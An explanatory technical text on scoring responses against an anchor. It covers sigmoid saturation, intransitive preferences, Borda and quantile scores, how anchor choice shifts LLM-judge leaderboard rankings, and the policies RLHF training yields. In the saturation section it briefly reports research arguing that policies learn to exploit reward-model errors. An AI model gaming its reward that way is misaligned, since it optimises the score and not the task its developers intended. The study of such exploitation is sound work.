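The constant is now inside the sigmoid, which is curved, so it changes some probabilities a lot and others hardly at all. The responses keep their order because the sigmoid is increasing, but the distances between their scores change. The table shows both scores for the running example, in which A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A response compared with itself gets a probability of 0.50.

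| Anchor | Log-odds of A, B, C | Probability for A, B, C | C's lead over B in log-odds | C's lead over B in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 3 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.95 | 2 | 0.22 |
| B | −1, 0, 2 | 0.27, 0.50, 0.88 | 2 | 0.38 |
| C | −3, −2, 0 | 0.05, 0.12, 0.50 | 2 | 0.38 |

With A as the anchor, going from A to B raises the score by 0.23 and going from B to C raises it by 0.22, so the two improvements look about equal. With C as the anchor, the first step raises the score by 0.07 and the second by more than five times as much, even though the responses and judges are the same. Like any uneven stretching of a reward scale, changing the anchor doesn't affect which response scores highest, but it can affect training.

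### Saturation

How much does the probability score register when a response gets slightly better? Let $d = r(y) - r(a)$ be the response's lead over the anchor. Differentiating the sigmoid gives

$$\frac{dp}{dd} = \frac{e^{-d}}{(1 + e^{-d})^2} = p(1-p).$$

The slope is largest when the response and the anchor are evenly matched, and it falls towards zero as either one pulls ahead.

| Lead over the anchor | Win probability | Sensitivity $p(1-p)$ | Gain in probability from 0.1 more points | Judgements needed, relative to a direct comparison |
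|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 4 times |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.019 | 5 times |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.004 | 22 times |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0006 | 150 times |

An anchored score is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that better and worse responses get almost the same score. Saturation is gradual, but when a response leads the anchor by 5 points, the score is nearly forty times less sensitive than when the two are evenly matched. Sensitivity falls by the same amount when the response trails by 5 points, so an anchor that is far too good is as uninformative as one that is far too bad.

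The last column follows from the standard error of the observed win rate, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for $n$ independent judgements. As the anchor gets more distant, this error shrinks with the square root of $p(1-p)$, but the effect we want to detect shrinks faster, in proportion to $p(1-p)$. Dividing the standard error by the slope converts it to points of reward and gives $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. For 100 judgements, that is 0.2 points at an even match and 1.2 points at a lead of 5.

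Suppose we have $N$ judgements to find out which of two nearly equal responses is better. If judges compare the two directly, the variance of the estimated gap is $4/N$. If we instead use half of the judgements to compare each response with an anchor, the variance is $4/(N\,p(1-p))$. Using an anchor multiplies the number of judgements we need by $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 even when the anchor is perfectly matched to both responses.

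Taking log-odds doesn't recover the lost information, because it magnifies the errors in win rates near 1 along with the differences between them. A response that leads the anchor by 5 points has an even chance of winning 100 out of 100 comparisons, in which case it has no finite estimate.

Some developers want the reward to saturate. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, start from a reward model and use $\sigma(r - r_a)$ as the reward, averaged over the anchors when there are several. They argue that very high scores from a reward model are often errors that the policy has learned to exploit, so a reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. The policy starts close to the base policy that supplies the anchors, so training begins on the steepest part of the curve.

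### Anchors when Bradley-Terry fails

So far the choice of anchor has affected distances and noise but never the order of the responses. The order was guaranteed by the Bradley-Terry model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues say that replacing pairwise preferences with single-response rewards is one of two important approximations that RLHF relies on. Suppose this approximation fails badly, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6.

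| Anchor | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | C, A, B |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A, B, C |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | B, C, A |

C scores above B when A is the anchor, but comes last when B is the anchor. Each anchor also orders the other two responses the opposite way from the judges' direct preference. With anchor A, for example, B scores below C even though judges who compare the two directly pick B 60% of the time. The log-odds score has the same problem. Moving from anchor A to anchor B raises the log-odds of A and B by 0.41 and lowers those of C by 0.81, so the change is no longer a constant shift.

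A cycle like this can arise even when each judge is consistent. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) describes a population of three groups. The first, with 40% of the population, ranks the responses $a$, $b$, $c$. The other two, with 30% each, rank them $c$, $a$, $b$ and $b$, $c$, $a$. Everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with their own fixed scores. Pooled, they prefer $a$ to $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ to $c$ 64% of the time and $c$ to $a$ 55% of the time. Language models used as judges also have intransitive preferences, according to work cited in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), and this makes rankings of models depend on the anchor.

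Scoring against an anchor can change the order of two responses even when the preferences contain no cycle. In Xing's example of uneven attention, X beats both Y and Z, but with Z as the anchor, Y scores 0.88 and X only 0.60.

When Bradley-Terry fails, the anchor is part of the definition of the score, so "C scores 0.6" is incomplete unless we name the anchor. We can't correct for the anchor afterwards, as we could under Bradley-Terry, because there is no single underlying quantity to correct to.

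### A pool of anchors

If one anchor is arbitrary, we might use many and average. Let $\mu$ be a distribution over anchors, such as all the responses in a dataset or everything a certain policy might write. The average win rate of $y$ is

$$\bar p_\mu(y) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ a)\big].$$

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) defines the preference for a response over a policy in this way. In voting theory, this average win rate is called the Borda count. In our running example, with a pool of A, B and C in equal shares and each response also facing itself, the average win rates are 0.27 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.78 for C. Averaging the log-odds instead gives −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67. These are the scores we got earlier by subtracting the mean, so centring is also a comparison with a pool.

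In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that averages of this kind are the only sound way to evaluate a policy from preference data alone. They require that the evaluation rise with the preference probability when there is just one response and one anchor, and that responses, prompts and anchors count in proportion to how often they occur. They prove that the only measures satisfying both conditions apply some increasing function to each preference probability and then average the results. The plain win rate and the average log-odds both qualify, so the theorem doesn't determine which of them to use, nor does it determine the anchor pool.

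A reward model trained in the ordinary way has a pool of its own, even though nobody chose it as an anchor. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose we know all the preference probabilities for one prompt, draw both responses in each pair from $\mu$, and let each response have any score. Training then reaches its minimum when, for every response,

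$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(a))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ a)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average win rate. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response. A response therefore has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher average win rate, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true.

This explains why the best Bradley-Terry fit in Xing's example put Y first although X beats it. The average win rates are 0.59 for Y, 0.57 for X and 0.34 for Z. As Munos and colleagues put it, a reward model implicitly compares a response with the distribution it was trained on. A real network can't assign arbitrary scores to each response, so its ranking may differ from the Borda count, but training pushes it toward that ranking.

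Developers who first reduce each pair to its majority verdict get a different rule, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. It ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, and would put X first. Neither rule is a mistake. The Borda count favours responses that do tolerably well against everything, and critics have long complained that this helps bland candidates against distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

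### Near-copies in the pool

An average win rate depends on what is in the pool, and the simplest way to test this is to add a copy of something already there. Procaccia and colleagues do this with their three groups. The table gives the average win rates before and after they add a second copy of $c$.

| Response | Pool of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Pool of $a$, $b$, $c$ and a copy of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.53 | 0.51 |
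| $b$ | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| $c$ | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Nobody's preferences have changed, but $b$ has overtaken $a$. Adding another $c$ favors $b$ because $b$ usually beats $c$, while $a$ usually loses to it.

If the Bradley-Terry model held, adding copies of a response could change the average win rates but not the order. Adding two copies of C to the running example lowers B's average win rate from 0.45 to 0.32, but B still comes second. The order does not change because a response with a higher score does better against every opponent than one with a lower score.

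Near-copies are common in practice. A language model asked the same question many times tends to repeat a few kinds of answer in slightly different words, so the number of opponents of each kind reflects the model's habits more than anyone's preferences. Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect of near-copies using descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance. When the dataset contained extra near-copies, descriptions about art received the highest average reward instead.

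Their remedy is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Near-copies then split one share, and the average rewards for the three topics hardly changed when the team added copies. The example is artificial, and the team doesn't claim it shows how often copies matter in real datasets. The weights also depend on a measure of distance between texts, so someone still has to decide which responses count as the same.

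### Quantiles among the base policy's responses

The quantile score of Balashankar and colleagues replaces a reward with the share of the base policy's responses that score lower. This is an average win rate against the responses that the base policy would write, where a higher reward wins by any margin and a tie counts as half a win.

With equal base probabilities, A, B and C get quantile scores of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. They would get the same scores if their rewards were 0, 1 and 100, because an increasing transformation of the rewards doesn't change which response wins each comparison. Errors in the unit or shape of the reward model's scale therefore don't affect the score, but the score also discards any information in the size of the gaps between rewards.

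If ties are negligible, the scores of the base policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. A response at quantile 0.9 is therefore better than 90% of what the base policy writes for that prompt, but it may be excellent on an easy prompt and useless on a hard one. If the base policy instead writes A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, B scores 0.925 and C scores 0.975. Their rewards are still 2 points apart, but their scores differ by only 0.05 because the base policy rarely writes either one.

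Estimating the score requires only samples from the base policy. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 responses per prompt and counted how many each new response beat. With $K$ samples, the error is at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2K)}$ for all responses at once, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 100 samples and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.14. It is of little use at the top of the scale, where every response that beats all 100 samples scores 1, even if some are better than others.

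A response's quantile also determines how best-of-$n$ selection changes its probability. If ties are negligible, best-of-$n$ returns a response at quantile $q$ $n q^{n-1}$ times as often as the base policy does. With four samples, a response at the median becomes half as likely and one at 0.9 becomes 2.9 times as likely. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to estimate how well best-of-$n$ would perform when a company sells access to a model without revealing its response probabilities.

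A quantile is a response's rank according to one scorer. On a set of school mathematics problems, the selected answer's score kept rising with $n$, while the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell.

### What a win rate needs and what it doesn't

We can estimate an average win rate without assuming anything about scores, noise or transitivity. We draw an opponent from the pool and a judge, record a win or a loss, and repeat. The average of the results estimates $\bar p_\mu(y)$, because $\bar p_\mu(y)$ is by definition the expected result of one draw. Cycles and disagreement between judges don't bias the estimate.

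The number of judgements required doesn't depend on a model of choice either. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of bounded quantities, guarantees an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence after 738 independent draws. Li derives this figure in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) for a closely related frequency, how often a model's scores put two responses in the same order as the judges. Li stresses that such a frequency is always relative to a stated distribution of pairs, and that the bound doesn't apply to the distribution we care about if the sample comes from a different one.

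A win rate measured this way depends on the pool of opponents and the judges, so it doesn't tell us how the response would do against an opponent from outside the pool. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, and nobody has compared A with C. As Zhang and Ranganath note, under the Bradley-Terry model about 78% must prefer A to C. Without the model, and assuming only that each judge ranks the three consistently, the figure could be anything from 30% to 100%. The win rate itself needs no such model, but a score that carries over to new opponents has to rest on some assumption like this and is only as reliable as that assumption.

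### An opponent or a guide

Papers on language models often use "reference answer" for two different things. One is the anchor, which the judge compares with the response before picking one of the two. The other is an answer that the judge is instructed to use as a guide when judging other responses. For a question about a tax deadline, the guide would contain the correct date.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open language models as judges on five sets of human preference judgements. The judges compared two responses while seeing a reference answer, usually written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. The prompt told them to check facts against this answer and consider how closely each response matched it. With this prompt, they chose the same response as the human annotators 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% without a reference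 answer. Agreement between pairs of judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. Earlier prompts that included a reference answer but said little about how to use it matched the annotators' choices only 74% to 75% of the time.

More agreement alone would be weak evidence of better judging, since judges who all copy the same flawed answer also agree. Accuracy rose here too, so such copying is unlikely to fully explain the increase in agreement.

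A guide changes the preference probabilities by giving the judge more information or changing what it bases its judgment on. An anchor doesn't affect the judge; it determines which of the probabilities we use as the score. Replacing an anchor with a better one lowers every response's win rate, but a better guide has no such general effect. An exact copy of the anchor scores 0.5, while an exact copy of the guide would do very well, particularly under another of the team's prompts, which has the judge compare responses only by their similarity to the guide.

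Scores against a weak anchor saturate, so good responses become hard to tell apart. A weak guide can instead lead the judge to penalize a response that improves on it. Shi and colleagues, for example, use a prompt that tells judges to discourage content that goes beyond the guide. A developer can also use both at once, with one answer as the opponent and another as the guide, and the score then depends on both answers.

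## How much the anchor changes model rankings

Benchmarks that rank language models provide the best evidence on how much the choice of anchor matters in practice. Comparing 22 models in all pairs takes 231 matchups, while using one of them as the anchor and comparing the others with it takes 21. Popular benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard therefore use a single anchor. A judge model compares every other model's responses with the anchor's on several hundred prompts, and the benchmark ranks the models by win rate.

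### Trying 22 models as the anchor

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues measured how much model rankings depend on the anchor. They used 22 models' responses to the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0, which are 500 difficult questions, many about software or mathematics, and 250 creative writing tasks. Five judge models each compared all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, the team fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all of that judge's comparisons to get an all-pairs ranking. They then made 22 more rankings, one with each model as the anchor, using only the comparisons that included the anchor.

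Agreement between rankings was measured with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Each ranking was also compared with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena in September 2025. The table gives results for six anchors with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Anchor | $\tau$ with all-pairs ranking | Pairs in a different order, of 231 | $\tau$ with human ranking | Informative comparisons |
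|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 6 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 11 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 18 | 0.571 | 57.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since Gemma's lead over o3 Mini reflects the order of just one pair of models. But o3, the strongest of the 22 models, was the worst anchor for all five judges, whether the rankings were compared with the all-pairs ranking or the human one. With o3 as the anchor and GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, $\tau$ with the all-pairs ranking fell to 0.662, which means 39 pairs of models changed order.

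Plotting $\tau$ against the anchor's own rank gives an inverted U, with the highest values for mid-ranked anchors and the lowest for those at the two ends. The same shape appears on AlpacaEval with 11 older models. With Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B as the anchor, one of the 55 model pairs is in a different order from the all-pairs ranking. With Falcon 40B, a weak model, 11 pairs differ, and with a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the model family that supplies AlpacaEval's official anchor, 6 differ.

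The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent than the evidence against o3. Llama 4 Maverick was the second-worst anchor with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, but better than average with either GPT-OSS judge. Even so, researchers often choose strong anchors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), for example, used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the anchor for Arena-Hard.

### Informative comparisons and sample size

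With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. All the other models have the same win-or-loss score on those prompts, so the results can't help rank them. We would expect this saturation from an anchor that is far too good.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor on the same prompt. The judges chose among five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win. The share of informative comparisons ranged from 45% with o3 as the anchor to 61% with o3 Mini, and this share accounted for 59% of the variance in $\tau$ between anchors.

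If the judge gives only wins and losses, even a perfectly placed anchor leaves about half of the pairs undecided on each prompt. When $k$ of the 21 other models beat the anchor, $k(21-k)$ of their 210 pairs get different results. This number is at most 110, or 52%, when $k$ is 10 or 11. The share can exceed 52% because the judge also records ties and how clear each win or loss is. The share for o3 is 45%, but it would be far lower if the judge did not distinguish slight losses from clear ones. A win rate ignores that distinction, so the 45% overstates how much can be learned about the other models from o3's win rates.

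The share of informative comparisons determines how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose we want to know which of two models is better. The sign test looks only at prompts where their verdicts differ, and asks whether one model does better on more than half of them. If the better model does so on 55% of these prompts, and we accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting its lead, we need about

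$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 617$$

informative prompts. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of prompts are informative, so the benchmark needs $617/0.45$, or 1,372 prompts. With o3 Mini it needs 1,012, which is still more than the 750 in Arena-Hard-v2.0.

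With 750 prompts and o3 as the anchor, the better model has to win about 57% of the informative prompts for the benchmark to detect the difference reliably. With o3 Mini as the anchor, it has to win about 56%. The benchmark can therefore separate clearly different models, but not close competitors. A test that accounts for how clear each win is needs somewhat fewer prompts. In the team's simulations, with 54% of comparisons informative, it needed 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

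Developers can identify a bad anchor without running the whole benchmark. Estimates of each anchor's share of informative comparisons, based on ten prompts, correlated with the full results at 0.86 or more, even when they included only a few of the models.

### More anchors or a better judge

Using several anchors helps, but less than avoiding a bad one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues added anchors one at a time in random order. The ranking from a single random anchor had an average $\tau$ of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, and $\tau$ rose as they added more, necessarily reaching 1 with all 22 because the two rankings then use the same data. Replacing o3 with a random anchor raises $\tau$ by about 0.10, while adding the other 21 models as anchors raises it by another 0.08 but requires many more comparisons.

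The team concludes that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge, although developers usually put more thought into the judge. The best and worst anchors differed by 0.16 to 0.30 in $\tau$ with the human ranking, depending on the judge. With all pairs compared, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18, from 0.333 for Qwen3 8B to 0.514 for GPT-OSS 120B. This comparison slightly exaggerates the anchor's relative effect, since the best and worst of 22 anchors will tend to lie further apart than the best and worst of five judges. The standard deviations avoid this problem and support the same conclusion, at 0.04 to 0.07 between anchors and 0.07 between judges.

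### Which yardstick?

The all-pairs ranking uses the same judge as the anchored rankings and includes their comparisons with the anchor. If the judge prefers long responses, both kinds of ranking will favour models that write them. A high $\tau$ therefore shows that an anchor reproduces the judge's all-pairs ranking with fewer comparisons, but that ranking could still be wrong.

Agreement with the human ranking was much lower. The average $\tau$ across anchors was 0.480, which means that about a quarter of the model pairs were in the opposite order. Comparing all pairs raised $\tau$ only to 0.495, and six of the 22 anchors scored higher. The team also reports an inverted U for the human ranking, but individual anchors often fare differently against the human ranking than against the all-pairs ranking. Qwen3 235B was the third-worst anchor by agreement with the all-pairs ranking and the second-best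 by agreement with the human one. Some of the gap between judges and humans may come from the prompts, because visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own.

These rankings average over hundreds of prompts, whereas reinforcement learning requires distinguishing between responses to a single prompt. For that purpose, the 500 prompts (two thirds of the total) on which o3 beat all 21 other models are more worrying than its $\tau$ of 0.818. If the reward were 1 for beating o3 and 0 for losing, all 21 models would have received 0 on those prompts.

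### How often judges contradict themselves

Intransitive preferences, like saturation, can cause an anchor to distort a ranking. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges have such preferences, using 20 models' responses to the AlpacaEval prompts. The judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, each compared every pair of responses twice in each order, and the team averaged the resulting probabilities.

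In four closely examined sets of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences as a judge were intransitive on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed widely in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% in every set. These counts treat any probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and they include cases where the judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C equal. Removing the tie rule leaves essentially only full cycles, and the rates fall to at most 2.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 2.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

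Many of the contradictions occur alongside position bias, the tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. In the set of similar models, GPT-4 Turbo had intransitive preferences on 68 prompts. On 67 of them, swapping the order of the responses reversed its choice for at least one pair.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models when they averaged over all prompts. When they used a single judgement per pair with the responses in random order, one cycle appeared: Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5 72B. Even the more careful averages didn't quite fit a single scale. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4 Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time.

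The team then used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings, and any two rankings gave the same rank to 61% of the models on average. Exact rank is a strict standard, so the rankings may agree more than these figures suggest. Swapping four separate pairs of neighbouring models would leave only 60% of the ranks unchanged but reverse the order of just 4 of the 190 pairs. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, repeated its evaluation with Claude Opus 4.1 as the anchor and found that win rates shifted but the ranking stayed largely the same.

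### A consistent judge can still reverse a ranking

Rankings can depend on the anchor even if the judge's preferences are always consistent. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds on every prompt, and half of the prompts are about coding and half about writing. Model X scores 2 on both, while model Y scores 5 on coding and 0 on writing. The weak anchor scores 0 on both, and the strong anchor scores 4 on both.

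| Model | Score on coding | Score on writing | Win rate against the weak anchor | Win rate against the strong anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Y | 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

X ranks first against the weak anchor, and Y ranks first against the strong one. Y's excellent coding helps it little against the weak anchor, because a score of 2 already wins 88% of the time. Against the strong anchor, Y's coding wins 73% of the time, and its poor writing puts it only slightly behind X, whose writing usually loses too. Switching from a weak anchor to a strong one therefore favours models that are sometimes outstanding over models with few bad responses.

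Averages over mixed prompts don't generally follow the Bradley-Terry model, even when each prompt does. Mixing could therefore explain a mismatch like the one between 68% and 72% without any intransitive judgements. Averaging the log-odds for each prompt would avoid the reversal in this example, because changing the anchor would then shift the scores of X and Y by the same amount. But the judge would have to report accurate probabilities on each prompt, including probabilities close to 0 and 1.

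### Alternatives to a single anchor

Xu and colleagues propose comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. They tested this method and AlpacaEval's single anchor against the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, after correcting both for judges' preference for long responses. Comparing all pairs raised Kendall's $\tau$ from 0.821 to 0.863, which reduced the number of model pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13 out of 190. The length correction made a much bigger difference, reducing the number from 35 to 17 with the single anchor.

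These values of $\tau$ are much higher than the roughly 0.5 that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the 20 models ranged from Vicuna 13B, a small early chatbot, to GPT-4o, and models that differ this much are easier to rank.

Adding a model to an all-pairs leaderboard means comparing it with every model already there. To save computation, Xu and colleagues designed a tournament in which a new model first meets a random opponent. After each comparison, the new model gets a provisional Bradley-Terry score and is matched with the closest-scoring model it hasn't yet faced. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so a leaderboard of 20 needs about five. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from comparing all pairs. They still depend on which models take part, as do any scores against a pool of opponents.

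Changing the judge's instructions did little to reduce intransitive preferences. For the set of similar models, giving GPT-4 Turbo a checklist for each prompt reduced intransitive cases from 68 to 64. Asking it to explain its reasoning before choosing made its choices depend less on the order of the responses, but raised intransitive cases to 153. *ELSPR* (2025) tries to improve the judge by removing intransitive preferences from its training data.

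Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an outside anchor when there are only three models to compare, because comparing all three pairs takes the same number of comparisons. A study that tests a new training method against an older one can compare the two directly. For a full leaderboard, they recommend using a model from the middle of the group as the anchor and suggest publishing its share of informative comparisons. As models improve, that anchor eventually falls below the middle of the group and becomes less useful.

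### How new anchors changed published scores

*AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) originally used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, as its anchor. On 3 January 2024 it switched to GPT-4 Turbo, to make the benchmark harder and reflect the state of the art. Although neither model had become worse, Vicuna 13B's win rate fell from 70.4% in the first version to 6.7% in the second, and GPT-4's fell from 95.3% to 22.1% (the second figure is for its March 2023 release).

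The gap between GPT-4 and Vicuna also shrank, from 25 percentage points to 15. GPT-4's log-odds fell by 4.3 and Vicuna's by 3.5. If the Bradley-Terry model held and only the anchor had changed, both would have fallen by the same amount. We can't attribute the difference to the anchor alone, because AlpacaEval changed the judge and its instructions at the same time.

A model's score also depends on how long its responses are compared with the anchor's. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary responses 64% of the time when the developers told it to give as much detail as possible, but only 23% of the time when they told it to be concise. Since March 2024, AlpacaEval has by default reported a corrected win rate, which estimates how a model would do if its responses were as long as the anchor's. The statistical model behind the correction can also predict win rates against other anchors, so it could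 be used to convert old scores if its assumptions hold.

Arena-Hard's first version used a March 2023 GPT-4 model as the anchor and a later GPT-4 model as the judge, according to *HelpSteer2* (2024). The second version uses a different anchor for each type of prompt. The leaderboards in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) use o3-mini for hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. o3-mini is a good anchor, judging by its share of informative comparisons.

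In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* data from the benchmark's first version, Athene-V2-Chat's average grade against the old anchor was 0.716 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second version, the model scored only 14.3% on hard prompts and 24.2% on creative writing. These numbers don't isolate the effect of the anchor, because the prompts also changed and an average grade isn't quite a win rate.

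Scores within the second version aren't all comparable either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 51.1% against o3-mini on hard prompts and 75.7% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing. The gap may only reflect the choice of anchors, because o3-mini could be harder to beat on hard prompts than Gemini 2.0 Flash is on creative writing.

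## What training maximises when the reward is a comparison

In reinforcement learning the anchored score is the reward, so the anchor influences what the policy learns to write, whereas on a benchmark it can only change the ranking of models that are already trained. Two anchors that rank every response identically can still lead to different policies.

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{u(y)/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For any two responses $y$ and $y'$,

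$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')}\,\exp\left(\frac{u(y) - u(y')}{\beta}\right).$$

The exponential is the factor by which training favours $y$ over $y'$.

### The best policy under three rewards

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response $y$ with raw reward $r(y)$ beats an anchor with score $r_a$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r_a)$. The probability reward is this chance of winning, and the log reward is its logarithm. The log-odds of winning equal $r(y) - r_a$, which differs from the raw reward only by a constant, so both give the same policy.

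The table shows how strongly each reward favours C over B when $\beta = 1$.

| Anchor | Anchor's score | Raw reward | Probability reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | −5 | 7.39 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| A | 0 | 7.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| B | 1 | 7.39 | 1.46 | 1.76 |
| C | 3 | 7.39 | 1.46 | 4.19 |
| Strong | 6 | 7.39 | 1.04 | 7.09 |
| Very strong | 10 | 7.39 | 1.001 | 7.38 |

The raw reward favours C over B by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, whatever the anchor. With A as the anchor, B and C both usually win, so the log and probability rewards favour C only slightly. With C as the anchor, the log reward favours C by a factor of 4.2 and the probability reward by a factor of 1.46.

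As the anchor gets stronger, the log reward approaches the raw reward, up to a constant. If $d = r(y) - r_a$ is a response's lead over the anchor, then $\ln \sigma(d) = d - \ln(1 + e^d)$. The second term approaches zero as $d$ becomes very negative, and $r_a$ cancels like any other offset. The probability reward, however, loses its signal, because all the probabilities approach zero and so do the differences between them.

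Both rewards lose their signal when the anchor is very weak. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes the same problem in game-playing agents, which, under Elo's model, get almost no gradient from training against a much weaker fixed opponent.

Using the same $\beta$ for all three rewards puts the probability reward at a slight disadvantage, because it can never span more than 1 point. Developers would normally pair it with a smaller $\beta$. But $\beta$ scales every difference equally, so it can't undo the sigmoid's curvature. With A as the anchor, a $\beta$ of 0.11 makes the probability reward favour C over B by a factor of 7.4, as the raw reward does, but it then favours B over A by a factor of 8.1 instead of 2.7. With the anchor that scores 10, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.0004 to match the same factor of 7.4. The developer would also need good estimates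 of tiny probabilities, since C beats that anchor about once in 1,100 comparisons and B about once in 8,100.

The rewards also differ in how much they can change the policy. Under the probability reward, training can't favour any response over another by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The log reward is bounded above but not below. It favours a response that always beats the anchor over one that ties with it by at most a factor of $2^{1/\beta}$, but it can push the probability of a bad response as low as the raw reward would.

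### Steady and erratic policies

The shape of the reward also determines how training treats risk. Suppose a steady policy's responses always score 1, while an erratic policy's responses score 3 or −2 with equal chance. The erratic policy might be making bold guesses that only the judge can check. If it could predict which guesses would score 3, it could give only those and avoid the risk.

| Reward | Anchor's score | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
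|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | any | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Probability | 0 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Probability | 3 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Log | 0 | −0.31 | −1.09 |
| Log | 3 | −2.13 | −2.85 |

The probability reward is higher for the steady policy when the anchor scores 0 and for the erratic one when the anchor scores 3. The switch happens at an anchor score of about 1.2. Against the anchor that scores 3, a response that scores 1 nearly always loses, so falling to −2 lowers the reward only slightly, while a response that scores 3 wins half the time.

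The sigmoid curves upwards below zero and downwards above it. A gamble is worth more than its average score where the reward curves upwards, and less where it curves downwards. Economists measure this effect with the absolute risk aversion, $-u''/u'$, where $u$ is the reward as a function of the score. A small gamble with variance $v$ is worth its average score minus about $\tfrac{1}{2}v$ times the risk aversion. If $p$ is the probability of beating the anchor, the risk aversion is 0 for the raw reward, $2p - 1$ for the probability reward and $p$ for the log reward. Maximising the probability reward therefore favours risk whenever the response is more likely to lose to the anchor than to beat it.

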